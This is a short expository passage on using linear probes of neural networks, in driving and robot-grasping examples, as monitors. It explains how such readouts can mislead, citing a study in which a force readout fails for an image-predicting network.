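If the operator only wants to know where the car is heading, a probe that extrapolates from the present state may be good enough, whether or not the network computes the same forecast. But a probe fitted on dry roads may keep forecasting dry-road motion on ice, even after the network has adjusted its steering.

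A forecast that the car will leave the lane assumes that the network keeps driving as usual, so it does not show whether braking would prevent the accident or cause a skid. To choose a response to the alarm, the operator also needs a separate simulator or a network that has passed tests on actions like braking.

A failed readout is also hard to interpret. Tan and colleagues trained networks on real-robot recordings that included force readings. When a network received the force but learned to predict only images, a linear readout of the current force had an R² of −0.16. The R² was 0.91 for an untrained network with the same inputs and 0.88 for a network that also learned to predict force. A monitor that relied on the first network could miss a dangerous grip even though the force sensor was working correctly.
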